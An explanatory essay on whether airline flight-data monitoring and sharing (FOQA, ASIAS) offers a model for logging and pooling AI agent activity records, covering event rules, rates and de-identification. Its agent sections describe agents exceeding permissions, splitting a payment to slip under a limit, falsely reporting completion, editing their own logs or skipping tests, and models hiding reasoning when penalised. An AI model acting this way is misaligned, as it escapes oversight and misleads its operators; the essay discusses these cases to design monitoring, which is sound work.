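# Airline Flight Data Sharing as a Model for Disclosing AI Agent Activity Data

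## What airlines record and share, and what the AI equivalent would be

Flight data monitoring is the routine recording and analysis of data from ordinary airline flights to find risks before they cause an accident. US airlines call it Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). An airline fits recorders to its aircraft and uses software to search the recordings for flights that strayed from normal operation, such as an approach that was too fast or a landing that was too hard. Almost all of these flights ended well. Since 2007, US airlines have also contributed data, with identities removed, to a shared system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, launched ASIAS with the industry.

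An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run code or operate websites. The software around it can also log each step. Like most flights, most of these tasks end without incident. Could companies pool their agents' routine records as airlines pool flight records, and would doing so make anyone safer?

### Four kinds of safety record

Aviation has four arrangements for recording and sharing information, each with a different purpose. People who want to borrow from aviation for AI often talk about "black boxes" and "incident reporting" as if they were one idea.

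The best-known recorder on an airliner is the crash recorder, or flight data recorder. US regulators first required it in 1958, and early models recorded six measurements: time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the time of radio transmissions. This history comes from *Aviation Safety* (1997), a study of the early FOQA programmes by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Engineers build the recorder to survive impact, fire and water, and it typically holds the last 25 hours of flight. It runs on every flight, but investigators normally read it only after an accident or serious incident, to reconstruct what happened to one aircraft.

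Routine flight data monitoring uses many of the same sensors as crash recorders, but the airline reads the data from all its equipped aircraft all the time, whether or not anything happened. Crash recorders of the 1990s were poorly suited to this because frequent access wore them out and they held too few hours and too few measurements. Airlines therefore installed a second device, the quick access recorder, which does not need to survive a crash and whose data a mechanic can retrieve during servicing.

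People in aviation also file written reports. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), airline employees report their own errors to the airline and the FAA, with protection from punishment. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, takes confidential reports from anyone in aviation. It began in 1976 and has collected hundreds of thousands of reports (Werfelman, 2025, *80 Years of Aviation Safety*). According to GAO, flight data show what happened to the aircraft, and reports are more likely to explain why. For example, a recording can show that an aircraft came down too steeply, but a pilot has to add that the controller kept the flight high until late, or that both pilots were on their fourth leg of the day.

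ASIAS, the fourth arrangement, combines flight data and written reports that many airlines already collect with radar tracks, weather and other government data. The FAA (2020) told Congress that 45 commercial carriers were taking part by that year and that the system had access to more than 31 million flight records and 500,000 written reports.

The argument for pooling data is that some dangers are too rare for any one airline to notice. In August 2006 a regional jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew used the wrong runway for take-off. It was the first fatal accident of that kind in 20 years. FAA analysts then searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. Jay Pardee, who ran the agency's safety analysis office, says in *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)*, Rosenkrans's 2008 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, that probably no single carrier's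 database would have revealed more than one. The example supports pooling, but it also shows that collecting records is not enough to reveal a danger. Most of the 5.4 million records were already in three databases, of written reports and of accidents and incidents, but the analysts found the pattern only after the crash, when they knew what to look for.

### Why routine monitoring yields rates

Written reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to write it down. The number of reports that an airline receives is therefore a product of three things:

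reports = flights × true rate of the problem × share of cases that people report

Nobody can tell from pilot reports alone which of two airports has the higher rate of steep approaches, because nobody knows what share of cases went unreported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline receives 20 reports from 20,000 landings at one airport and 5 reports from 1,000 landings at another. The first airport has more reports, but the second has five times as many per landing. If pilots report one case in twenty at the first airport and one in two at the second, the true rates are 2% and 1%, so the first airport is worse.

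Routine monitoring removes most of the difficulty of calculating how often flights break a rule. Software applies the same rule to every recorded approach, so the airline knows how many flights it examined and how many broke the rule. The airline needs data from uneventful flights too, because the rate is calculated over all flights examined.

Flight recordings revealed a large gap between what pilots reported and what happened. US airlines had long required pilots to report flying faster than the permitted speed for a given wing-flap setting, but recordings showed that this happened more often than anyone had realised, according to the FAA's proposed rule on these programmes, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000). Pilots were not necessarily hiding these events. Crews miss them because they can be very brief and occur in the busiest part of the flight. Approaches to major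 US cities in which the aircraft was still descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute at a height of 500 feet were also generally much more common than the industry had thought. The FAA reported that these approaches became less frequent after airlines shared the findings with their pilots. An airline relying only on pilots' accounts could not have known how common these events were or that the approaches had become less frequent.

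Airlines can also track a value without setting a limit for it. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), describes a "routine operational measurement", which is a snapshot of a chosen value at a fixed point on every flight analyzed. An airline might take each flight's maximum airspeed on final approach and plot the distribution. If the distribution shifts upwards over a year, the airline can see the change even though few flights have crossed a limit.

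This monitoring covers every flight only for aircraft with the right recorder, which were a minority in the 1990s. For its demonstration project, the FAA bought recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines. The software also detects only the events that someone has defined, and it does not account for context. GAO described a landing that the software flagged because the pilot used a lot of rudder. Analysts deleted the event because a crosswind justified the rudder use.

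### One flight, from the aircraft to a national trend

Take a flight that descends a little too fast on its approach and then lands normally.

During the flight, sensors send their readings to a unit that formats them and passes them to the quick access recorder. Each measured quantity is called a parameter, and most are sampled about once a second. Aircraft in the late 1990s provided 200 to 500 parameters; by 2004, some recorders could handle more than 2,000. Every 3 to 20 days, a mechanic replaces the disk or memory card, and the airline sends the removed one to a central office. Wireless transfer after landing makes the swap and delivery unnecessary.

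At the office, software turns the raw recording into usable values and compares them with the airline's limits. An event is a specified departure from expected operation, and GAO found that airlines typically defined 40 to 80 events for each type of aircraft. The fast descent counts as one of these events, and the software grades its severity. The software also moves the flight number and the day of the month into a separate, controlled file. After that, only the gatekeeper, usually a pilot the union has chosen, can link the event to a crew.

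A small team, mostly airline pilots, then checks whether the event was real. If the data don't explain it, the gatekeeper may phone the crew. Otherwise the event is added to a count, such as fast descents per airport per month. These counts can reveal problems that disciplining pilots would not fix. One airline in GAO's study found that fast descents were much more frequent at one runway than elsewhere. It concluded that air traffic control was bringing aircraft in too high, which forced pilots to descend steeply. The airline took the finding to the FAA, and the approach was changed.

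An airline can share a flight's data in two forms. The FAA may receive it as part of aggregate data (counts, averages and trends over many flights) that doesn't show individual flights. ASIAS can work with the flight's own record after encrypting and removing whatever would identify it, and can join that record to the radar track, the weather and any written report about the same flight. As of 2020, staff still did much of this joining by hand, which the FAA called laborious.

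The flight now counts as one more approach and one more fast descent in the national figures. According to ASIAS, airlines can use such figures as anonymous benchmarks for their own operations. Safety teams use them to watch trends and check whether earlier remedies are working. The main safety team for airlines is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government-industry group that turns shared findings into voluntary safety measures.

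### How the arrangement came about

Airlines monitored their own flight data decades before they pooled it. GAO traced the British Airways programme to 1962, when it mainly checked the airworthiness of aircraft rather than how pilots flew them. Trans World Airlines tried a limited version in the late 1960s, and All Nippon Airways began in 1974. Most US airlines did not follow. In 1992 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that had studied the subject for the FAA, coined the name FOQA and urged the agency to promote voluntary programmes through a demonstration project.

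The Americans held back mainly because they feared how others would use the data. In February 1995 the head of the FAA promised in a letter that the agency would not use FOQA data to punish participating airlines or their employees. A $5.5 million demonstration project followed in July. By the end of 1997 about 33 foreign airlines had programmes of this type, but only four US airlines did, and airlines and pilot unions were complaining that the FAA had not put its promise into a regulation. The FAA issued one in October 2001. Under its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), an airline with an approved programme gives the agency aggregate data and is protected from enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

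ASIAS began in October 2007 and had access to data from seven airlines six months later. Rosenkrans counted 20 US airlines with FOQA programmes and 61 with ASAPs at the time. FOQA is still voluntary and still growing. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a January notice, the FAA counted 57 carriers with existing programmes and expected 12 new ones.

The pool opened 45 years after the British Airways programme. By then, airlines had long experience analysing their own data and a good idea of which events were worth counting.

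### What an agent's record contains

Suppose that a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice in an email, looks up the purchase order, finds that the amounts differ, writes to the supplier, receives a corrected invoice, asks a manager to approve the payment and then makes it. The harness, meaning the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions, can log every step. The resulting agent telemetry would include:

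- the company's standing instructions and the particular request
- the version of the model, and the text that it produced at each step
- each tool call, with its details, its time and the result that came back
- the permissions that the agent held, and any action that the harness blocked
- the manager's approval or refusal
- how the task ended, so far as the software could tell

Agents are easier to monitor than aircraft in one respect, because no mechanic has to retrieve a disk to collect the data. But an agent's record is usually split among several companies, whereas an airline's recorder stores data from the whole flight in one place.

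| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text going into and out of the model, including requests to use a tool | What the tool did, beyond what the harness passed back; whether the result was right |
| Harness maker | The order of steps, tool calls, permissions and approvals, if the product sends these home | The purpose of the task; effects in the customer's other systems |
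| Deploying business | Its instructions, its own system logs, the people who gave approval, the outcome | Other customers' experience with the same model |
| Cloud provider | Programs run, network connections, use of accounts and machines | What any of this activity was for |

How these records are split among companies varies. One company may supply the model, the harness and the cloud. A business that runs a downloadable model on its own machines may hold nearly all the records, leaving the developer with none. Contracts and privacy settings also limit what each party keeps and for how long. Usually, though, someone would have to combine records from two or three companies to get the equivalent of one flight's data.

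Flight data are also more uniform than agents' records. Altitude means the same thing at every airline, and every flight has a take-off and a landing. An agent's record is mostly text, including customers' letters, code and occasionally passwords. Paying a supplier and repairing software have no phases in common. The text may include the model's own account of its reasoning, which seems to supply the explanation that flight data lack. This account is weaker evidence than a pilot's report, because the stated reasons may not be what produced the model's behaviour.

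Allowing for these differences, the four aviation arrangements carry over fairly directly to AI agents. Reading one agent's log after it has deleted a database is like reading a crash recorder. Running the same checks over all of a company's agent logs, including logs of uneventful, successful tasks, is the equivalent of flight data monitoring. An engineer who writes up a near miss, which caused no harm but could have, is filing the equivalent of an ASAP or ASRS report. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme from August 2026, is a reporting scheme of this kind. An AI version of ASIAS would need many companies to do the routine monitoring and then combine their results.

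### Four levels of disclosure

"Sharing" can mean anything from a locked file at one company to a public website. It helps to fix four levels.

1. Inside the company. The full record stays here, and few people can see it. Airlines treat detailed flight data this way, and in 1997 three of the four US airlines with programmes destroyed it within 30 days.
2. To a neutral holder, an organisation that neither competes with the contributors nor regulates them. For ASIAS this is the MITRE Corporation.
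3. To a regulator. The FAA receives aggregate data from approved programmes. In 1997 it did not get even that: its staff looked at trends on the airlines' premises.
4. To the public. Very little airline flight data comes this far, and federal law allows the FAA to withhold what airlines submit voluntarily. Outsiders see totals, some findings and the resulting changes in procedure.

The form of the data changes from one level to the next. An airline can keep the complete recording, let a neutral holder work with a de-identified version and give the regulator only the monthly count. An AI company could in principle treat its agents' logs the same way. It could withhold the supplier's letter but report that the agent tried to make a payment without approval, along with the number of payments it handled properly. The airline model's usefulness here depends on whether that number can be made reliable,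 comparable between companies and safe to share.

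## Deciding what to record and which events to count

An airline's monthly count of fast descents depends on the rule that defines a fast descent. If the airline changes the rule, the count can change even for the same flights. Companies that want comparable counts from their AI agents would have to write similar rules and make sure their logs contain the data needed to apply them.

### From a reading to a rate

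To define a FOQA event, an airline starts with a parameter and a limit. The FAA's 2004 guidance, which the agency still lists as active, gives the example of roll angle, or how far the aircraft tips to one side. The software records an event whenever the angle exceeds 45 degrees, and the airline can add a second limit at 60 degrees for more severe events. The airline uses the 45-degree events to track trends, but the gatekeeper may phone the crew about a bank of 60 degrees.

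Many rules also include a duration, so that a momentary spike in a reading doesn't count. The rule for excessive power on the ground, for example, requires low ground speed and high engine speed together for a set number of seconds.

The FAA provides a sample table of events, but it leaves most of the limits as "x". Each airline fills them in from its own manuals, training standards and aircraft limits, so two airlines can both report "approach speed high" and mean different things.

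The rules also depend on what the aircraft records. A warning horn sounds if the crew starts a take-off with the aircraft wrongly set up, and a bad trim setting is one of the usual causes. Some aircraft don't record trim, and if they don't record the warning either, the software will miss every warning that trim caused.

The last step is to divide the number of events by the number of flights examined. Among corporate operators in a programme run by the Flight Safety Foundation, the rate of unstable approaches fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. More operators joined over those years, so part of the fall may be due to the change in membership rather than better flying.

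### One definition in full

An unstable approach is one in which the aircraft nears the runway too high, too fast, out of line or not set up to land. Turning that description into a rule takes a surprising amount of work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) coordinates Data4Safety, which pools flight data much as ASIAS does. The programme's members needed one rule for many airlines and aircraft types, and they published it in EASA's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), which isn't official guidance.

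The software checks 12 criteria once the aircraft is below 1,000 feet. Four of them are:

| Criterion | First limit | Second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast descent | Over 1,200 feet per minute for 5 seconds | Over 1,500 feet per minute for 3 seconds |
| High airspeed | Over 20 knots above reference speed for 3 seconds | Over 35 knots above it for 3 seconds |
| Steep bank | Over 15 degrees for 3 seconds | Over 30 degrees for 3 seconds |
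| Late landing gear | Any extension below 1,000 feet, or gear not down | None |

The reference speed depends on the aircraft's weight and the position of its wing flaps. Severity depends on which limit the aircraft breaks and at what height. An approach counts as unstable if the aircraft breaks the limits for three different criteria between 1,000 and 500 feet, or for any one criterion below 500 feet.

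In EASA's example chart, an airliner that weighs 65 tonnes and has its flaps at 40 degrees has a reference speed of 141 knots. If, at 800 feet, it flies at 165 knots for four seconds and descends at 1,300 feet per minute for six seconds, it breaks two limits, which isn't enough for the approach to count as unstable. The approach would count as unstable if the airliner also banked at 18 degrees for four seconds before reaching 500 feet, or if the fast descent continued for another six seconds below 500 feet.

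The programme's experts arrived at these numbers by testing the rule on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models and revising it repeatedly. When they set the fast-descent limit at 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds, the software wrongly flagged many approaches. It also produced false events at runways without the radio beams that guide aircraft down, because the instruments gave random readings there. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, had similar trouble in a trial described in its *Flight Data Monitoring Based Precursors Project Part 1*. The trial's approach analysis needed program changes and adjusted constants before it worked properly.

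Low engine thrust was harder still to define, because no single limit suited every engine. The experts instead counted the lowest 1% of thrust readings for each combination of aircraft and engine as low. This method finds approaches that are unusual for their fleet. But if an airline recalculates the limit every year, the method can't show whether the whole fleet is improving, because about 1% of readings will always fall below the limit.

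### When the data are missing or inconsistent

Even a good rule for which events to count needs complete data. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2013), in *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, found that ASIAS still had data quality problems six years after its launch. One airline captured only about 60 to 75 percent of the flight data it generated each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the recordings. Sensors failed at some airlines, and data got lost in transmission. The FAA and MITRE could spot these faults but could only ask the airlines to fix them.

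Missing data matter most when the missing flights differ from the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airline makes 10,000 flights and captures data from 7,000, of which 140 have an event. The measured rate is 2%. If the maintenance shortage is worst at a mountain airport where events are common, the rate among the missing 3,000 flights might be 4%, which would make the true rate 2.6%. If the airline then hired more mechanics and captured more of those flights, its measured rate would rise even if its flying were no less safe. The airline knows how many flights it made, so it can publish the share it captured next to the rate.

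Airlines sorted their written ASAP reports into inconsistent categories, and important details such as the location often appeared only in the narrative. MITRE translated the reports into a common set of categories, used software to classify them and extracted locations from the text. Because people choose what to report, it treated the reports only as signs of possible risk, to be read alongside other data. Agent logs are mostly text, so a shared pool of them would need common categories and similar text processing from the start.

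### Five events for agents

There is no accepted list of events for AI agents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that methods and even terminology were still immature. The March report, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Event counts suit some of these better than others, since a log can show that an agent exceeded its permissions but not whether the system is good for society.

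Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from incidents that caused harm and work out what an investigator would need to explain them. They identify three kinds of information:

- activity logs, which can include the user's prompts, the agent's browsing history and its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts)
- documentation of the system and access to it, covering things like training and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model
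- information about the tools the agent used

Routine monitoring needs less than this for each session, but it needs the information from every session, in a form that software can check.

A common format would help. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, defines shared names and fields for model calls and tool calls, such as the model called and the tool used. Two companies that use these conventions can count tool calls the same way. But a company also has to record facts about its own business, such as whether a payment needed a manager's approval.

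A first set of events might look like this:

| Event | Rule | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Action outside granted permission | The agent attempts a tool call that its permissions do not cover | The permissions in force at that moment; the call and its target; whether the harness blocked it |
| Human stops a run | A person cancels the run or withdraws the agent's access before the agent reports that it has finished | Who or what ended the run (a person, a time limit, a crash); when; the steps just before |
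| Unapproved action on an outside system | The agent changes something on a system that its company does not control, and no approval matches the action | A list of the company's own systems; whether the call read or changed data; each approval, with its scope and who gave it |
| False report of completion | The agent reports success, but a separate check finds that the task is not done | The agent's final report; the result of a check that the agent did not run |
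| Interference with a check | The agent alters, skips or disables a test, log or permission setting that applies to its own run | A list of the protected checks; every change to them, stored where the agent cannot edit it |

Suppose the agent that pays a company's suppliers may pay up to $10,000 without asking. If it tries to pay $12,000 and the harness blocks the payment, that is an event of the lowest severity. Three or more such attempts in one run could count as the middle level. The number of attempts plays the role that duration plays in flight data, because it separates one stray call from repeated attempts. A forbidden payment that goes through would be an event of the highest severity.

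If the agent splits the bill into two payments of $6,000, neither breaks the limit, so the software finds no event, even though the log contains both. Someone would have to notice the pattern and rewrite the rule to add up all the payments for one invoice. Data4Safety's experts revised their rule in much the same way, by looking at its errors.

Permission rules also miss harm an agent does with legitimate access. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. If the user's permissions covered those changes, the agent broke no permission rule. The other events might still catch such a case, for instance if the user stopped the run.

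When a person stops an agent's run, the agent may have done something wrong, or the person may have just changed their mind. Airlines face a similar problem with go-arounds, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. The FAA's sample table includes a go-around with no other event on the approach, which airlines can take as a sign that air traffic control ordered it. A company could likewise assume that a stop in an otherwise clean run was probably a change of plan, and look more closely at stops that come straight after a blocked action.

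An agent that falsely reports completing a task isn't necessarily lying. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to fix a bug because the software around it didn't pass on all the error messages. To distinguish this from a claim that the agent had reason to doubt, the log must store both the tool's full output and the part that the agent received. A false completion will also be recorded only if someone checks the work separately. A company that checks nothing will report no false completions, so each company should calculate its rate only from the runs it checked.

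### Per session, per tool call or per hour

Airlines can divide the number of hard landings by the number of flights because nearly every flight has one landing. An agent's session could be a single question or a day of programming, so the number of chances for something to go wrong varies from session to session.

The table compares two agents that each produced 1,200 events in a month. All the figures are invented.

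| | Coding agent | Customer service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Sessions | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Tool calls | 4,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Running time | 20,000 hours | 40,000 hours |
| Events per 1,000 sessions | 30 | 3 |
| Events per 1,000 tool calls | 0.3 | 1 |
| Events per 1,000 hours | 60 | 30 |

The coding agent looks ten times worse per session and twice as bad per hour, but the customer service agent looks more than three times worse per tool call. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct, and a company could choose whichever made its product look best.

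Running time is the least reliable of the three. Each customer service session in the table lasts six minutes, but the agent may spend five of them waiting for the customer to type. If the company counts only the minutes when the agent is working, its running time falls to about 6,700 hours and its rate rises to about 180 events per 1,000 hours, three times the coding agent's rate. Faster chips would also raise both agents' hourly rates, even if the agents did exactly the same things. Counting tool calls can also mislead, because an agent can write one script that deletes 50 files and run it in a single call.

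The best denominator is usually the number of opportunities for the event. For an action outside permission, that is the number of calls the harness checked against the permissions. For a false report of completion, it is the number of success reports someone verified. For a human stop, it is the number of runs a person could have stopped. Companies should still publish session, call and hour totals so that others can recalculate the rates.

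Companies should also count the sessions affected. If one agent stuck in a loop made 900 of a company's 1,200 forbidden calls, that company has a different problem from one whose 1,200 calls were spread across 1,200 customers.

### Are "permission" and "autonomy" firm enough to count?

The main objection to pooling agent data is that each company would count something different, and that even one company's count would lose its meaning with every new model. Airlines record physical facts such as altitude and speed, but an agent's permissions are whatever a company wrote in a settings file, and the company may change them next month.

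This contrast is weaker than it appears, because airlines count events rather than speeds, and what counts as an event depends on choices. At 165 knots with its flaps at 40 degrees, the 65-tonne airliner is too fast, because the first speed limit is 161 knots. With its flaps at 30 degrees, the reference speed rises to 148 knots and the limit to 168, so the same speed is acceptable. When a recording has no usable flap reading, EASA suggests assuming a fixed setting such as 40 degrees. The software can then report excessive speed on a flight that was within its limit.

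Pilots argue about these definitions too. In *Fact or Fiction?*, an article for the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, Bordenave imagines a pilot demanding to know whether the analysts allowed for the strong winds at Lajes Airfield. He complains that discussions of unstable approaches focus on scoring and single events instead of trends. Standard definitions also came late. EAFDM, a voluntary group of European authorities, was still offering airlines a common set of measures in *Developing Standardised FDM-Based Indicators* (2016), 54 years after British Airways began its programme.

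Agent logs contain many hard facts, such as whether the permission list at 14:02 included payments of that size and whether the bank received the order. "Autonomy" isn't a fact of this kind, and none of the five events relies on it. A company that wants to track something similar can count the tool calls between consecutive human inputs.

The objection is much stronger for comparisons between companies. With flight data, a data holder can ignore each airline's own limits and apply one rule to everybody's recordings, as Data4Safety did. It can't do this with permissions, because each company sets its own. A company that lets its agent do anything will record no actions outside permission, while a careful company with tight limits may record hundreds, so publishing those rates would reward the less careful company.

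A pool could get around this by counting a short, fixed list of actions, regardless of what each company's settings allow. The list might include moving money, deleting data, changing who has access to a system and altering anything on an outside system. For each action, the company would record whether a person had approved it. This would leave out many events that matter inside one company, but the counts would at least measure the same thing at every company.

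New models cause a separate problem. The FAA warns airlines that mixing data from old and new definitions of an event can spoil a trend. It also says that an airline typically needs three to six months between first recording data and formally starting its programme. An AI company may well replace its model in that time. Other parts of the system can change too. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which Ezell and colleagues trace to a change in its system prompt.

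Each record should include the versions of the model, the system prompt, the harness and the event rule. When a rule changes, the company can run the old and new versions over the same logs. If it counts 1,200 events in a month under the old rule and 1,500 under the new one, the rule change accounts for the difference. This works only if the company keeps the raw logs long enough, which will conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

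Running both rules doesn't help when the work itself changes. People give harder jobs to better models, so a new model may have a higher event rate overall even if its rate is lower than the old one's on the same jobs. Comparing similar tasks, such as supplier payments of a similar size, partly solves this. With these precautions, a company could probably follow trends within one kind of task, but a single industry-wide rate of "unsafe agent actions" would mean very little.

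### Who writes the log

Sensors and recorders produce flight data regardless of what the crew thinks happened. An agent's log usually comes from the harness, which is a reasonable equivalent as long as the agent can't alter the log. But an agent that can run code on the same machine may be able to edit or delete the log, perhaps just to clear disk space. The harness should send each entry immediately to separate storage that the agent has no password for. If it also numbers the entries, a missing one will leave a visible gap.

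An agent's chain of thought can help analysts explain an event, but they should count events based on what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. However, the same research found that penalising a model for such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour. Rao and colleagues also list identifying deceptive behaviour as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

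The best check is a record from the system that the agent acted on. For the agent that pays suppliers, that record is the bank statement, which neither the agent nor the harness can alter. If the harness logged 410 payments and the bank made 412, someone needs to investigate the two unlogged payments. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that both the business deploying an agent and the provider of a tool can keep logs. The business's log is better for seeing how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the provider's for seeing what the tool itself did. When one agent continues another's work, investigators may have to join both agents' logs to see the whole task. Rao and colleagues name logging across scattered infrastructure as a separate challenge.

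Logs that an agent can't alter may still be incomplete, because the company controls their collection. The airline that captured 60 to 75 percent of its data lost the rest through a staff shortage, even though no pilot could tamper with its recorders. An AI company could also lose logs unintentionally, or it could stop collecting the embarrassing ones. Billing records offer a partial safeguard because they show how many sessions customers paid for. A company could publish the share of those sessions that have complete logs next to every event rate.

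An outside auditor could go further and plant test events, for example by having an agent make a forbidden call and checking that the call is counted. The FAA suggests that airlines make similar checks by validating their sensors and comparing FOQA readings with those from the crash recorder and with what people on board observed.

Matching a harness log to a bank statement or a bill requires details that appear in both, such as an account number, a session number or an exact time. Those details can also identify the customer.

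## Removing identities while keeping the data useful

Airline data is also hard to anonymize without making it less useful. An analyst looking into a bad landing approach needs to know the airport, the weather and sometimes what the pilots were thinking, but a manager can work out who was flying from just a date and a flight number. Airlines therefore let analysts see what the aircraft did, but only the gatekeeper can find out who flew it.

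### How an airline protects its crews

The gatekeeper's powers come from an agreement between the airline and its pilots. Under the FAA's guidance, they negotiate it during the planning stage, before the airline installs any equipment. In the FAA's sample plan, the airline promises never to discipline a pilot based on FOQA data. An airline without a pilots' union makes this promise in a company policy instead.

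European Union law requires airlines to monitor flight data on aeroplanes over 27 tonnes and requires the monitoring to be non-punitive. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum's *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015) covers eight points that an airline and its crews should settle in a signed document, including who may see the data, how long the airline keeps them and when it may withdraw confidentiality.

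In the earlier example of the flight that descended too fast and then landed normally, the memory card still holds identifying details when it leaves the aircraft. The mechanic who removes it may work for an outside contractor, so the forum wants the agreement to cover this stage as well. At the office, software de-identifies the record. The FAA (2004) defines de-identification as removing anything that points to a particular flight, date or crew.

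If the analysts want the crew's account, the gatekeeper must first agree to the contact. IFALPA's *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), from the international federation of pilots' unions, allows the pilot to decline to talk and bars the airline from punishing a pilot who does. The gatekeeper reports what the pilot said, but not who the pilot was. IFALPA also wants airlines to monitor the number of calls, because overuse would make them less valuable.

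Sometimes the team needs to know whether the same pilot keeps having the same trouble. The European forum suggests giving each pilot a code number, so the team can see that one pilot keeps making fast descents without knowing who the pilot is. If the pattern suggests poor practice, the airline may identify the pilot and arrange training.

Pilots and airlines don't entirely agree on who should decide to lift confidentiality. Under IFALPA's template, the monitoring group, which includes the union's representative, must agree unanimously before the gatekeeper identifies anyone. The European forum would allow identification for gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern. It wants airlines to seek a common position with the crew's representatives, but says the representatives' opinion shouldn't bind managers in decisions about risk.

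The link between a flight and its crew is also temporary. In the FAA's sample plan, the office has seven business days from receiving the data to check whether they are valid. It then destroys the link, and nobody can contact the crew about later questions. The European forum mentions six months as one option, with the de-identified data kept for five years. A shorter period protects pilots better but gives the airline less time to realise that it needs to ask them something. Official investigations override these limits. In the EU, the airline must then keep the original data for 60 days, and investigators are entitled to a copy.

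Pilots' unions were once wary of these programmes but now defend them. Jangelis (2026), writing for the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, told the FAA in March that the plans airlines submit for approval help build pilots' trust. The association asked the agency to keep reviewing existing programmes as well as new ones.

### What ASIAS removes, and how Fusion joins the rest

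Removing crew identities from flight data does little to protect the airline. AVweb's *FOQA*, a legal article published before the FAA issued its rule on FOQA programmes, pointed out that a record without a pilot's name could still lead to a penalty against the company.

Under the FAA's guidance, airlines should generally remove anything that identifies them from aggregate data before it leaves their premises. The agency does not expect airlines to send it data that could identify pilots. Airlines also review and approve any data they share with the industry before its release, according to the FAA's 2026 supporting statement, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*.

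In the first years of ASIAS, airlines kept the source data on their own servers. Software there sent de-identified aggregates to MITRE, encrypted and in one direction, as Rosenkrans described. MITRE signed an agreement with each airline on how to prepare the aggregates. The FAA told Congress that this arrangement made the analysis tools inefficient, and that the airlines agreed to central storage once they trusted the system.

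ASIAS now removes the tail number (the registration painted on the aircraft) as the data come in, because anyone with a tail number and a date could look up the flight.

Joining several records of one flight makes anonymity harder to preserve. ASIAS does this through a process called fusion, which first combines the tracks from different radars into a single path from departure to arrival. It then adds the airline's flight data, reports from pilots and controllers, and the weather. The process must establish that a radar track, a recording and a pilot's report all describe the same flight. The obvious way is to compare flight numbers and dates, which are the details the airlines want to hide.

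ASIAS encrypts and removes flight-specific information before it combines the records. The FAA's report to Congress doesn't describe the method, but in a standard one, software uses a secret key to turn the flight number and date into a code before deleting them. Flight 482 on 9 March might become 7QX41 in the recording, and the same key would produce 7QX41 from the pilot's report. An analyst can then match the two records without ever seeing the flight number. The key has to stay secret, because anyone who had it could encode every flight in that day's timetable and see which one became 7QX41.

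Weather raises a similar difficulty because looking up the wind requires knowing the time and place. NASA developed a system that linked airport weather to flight data without showing analysts the flight number, airline or pilot. One general way to do this is to add the useful fact, such as "tailwind of 8 knots", before deleting the identifying one, such as "16:42 on 9 March".

ASIAS finished a demonstration that joined flight data to pilots' reports in September 2015, eight years after its launch. By 2017, it had a prototype that also merged radar data.

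Combined records can reveal more than they did separately. Public websites show the paths of most airline flights, so someone could match a detailed track to a flight even without its number. IFALPA warns that a combination of data might identify individuals, and it leaves each airline and union to agree on a definition of "identifiable data". Because removing fields doesn't fully protect identities, ASIAS also needs rules on who may query the pooled data.

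### Whose identity is in an agent's log

A flight recording contains no names and nothing about the passengers. Someone can identify the pilots only by looking up who was on duty. An agent's log can identify many more people and several companies. The table uses the agent that pays a company's suppliers as its example.

| Who | Where they appear in the log | What they might fear |
|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the agent the task | Account name; wording of the request | Their employer judging their work |
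| The company's customers and suppliers | Letters, invoices, bank details | Strangers reading their private business |
| The deploying business | Its instructions, prices and system names | Rivals learning its terms; criminals learning its weak points |
| Staff who approve or stop actions | Approvals and refusals, with times | Blame for approving a bad payment |
| The developer of the model | Model name and version; characteristic errors | Bad publicity; rivals learning its failure rate |

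The pilots' agreement carries over best to staff. Suppose the log shows that a manager approved 40 payments in two minutes. If the company disciplines her for it, her colleagues will learn to give approvals by phone, where no log records them. If a gatekeeper asks her about it instead, she may explain that the agent requests approval so often that nobody could read every request, which is a problem the company can fix.

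Suppliers and customers have no union to negotiate for them. A plumber whose bank details are in an invoice may not know that an agent read it. The simplest way to protect him is to keep his details out of the shared data.

The developer's identity is the hardest to remove, because event counts mean little without the model version, and the version reveals the developer. The data holder will have to know who the developer is. It could replace the name with a code before other companies see the data, but they might still recognise the model. For example, they could identify "Developer C" if it changed versions on the day that a well-known company released a new model.

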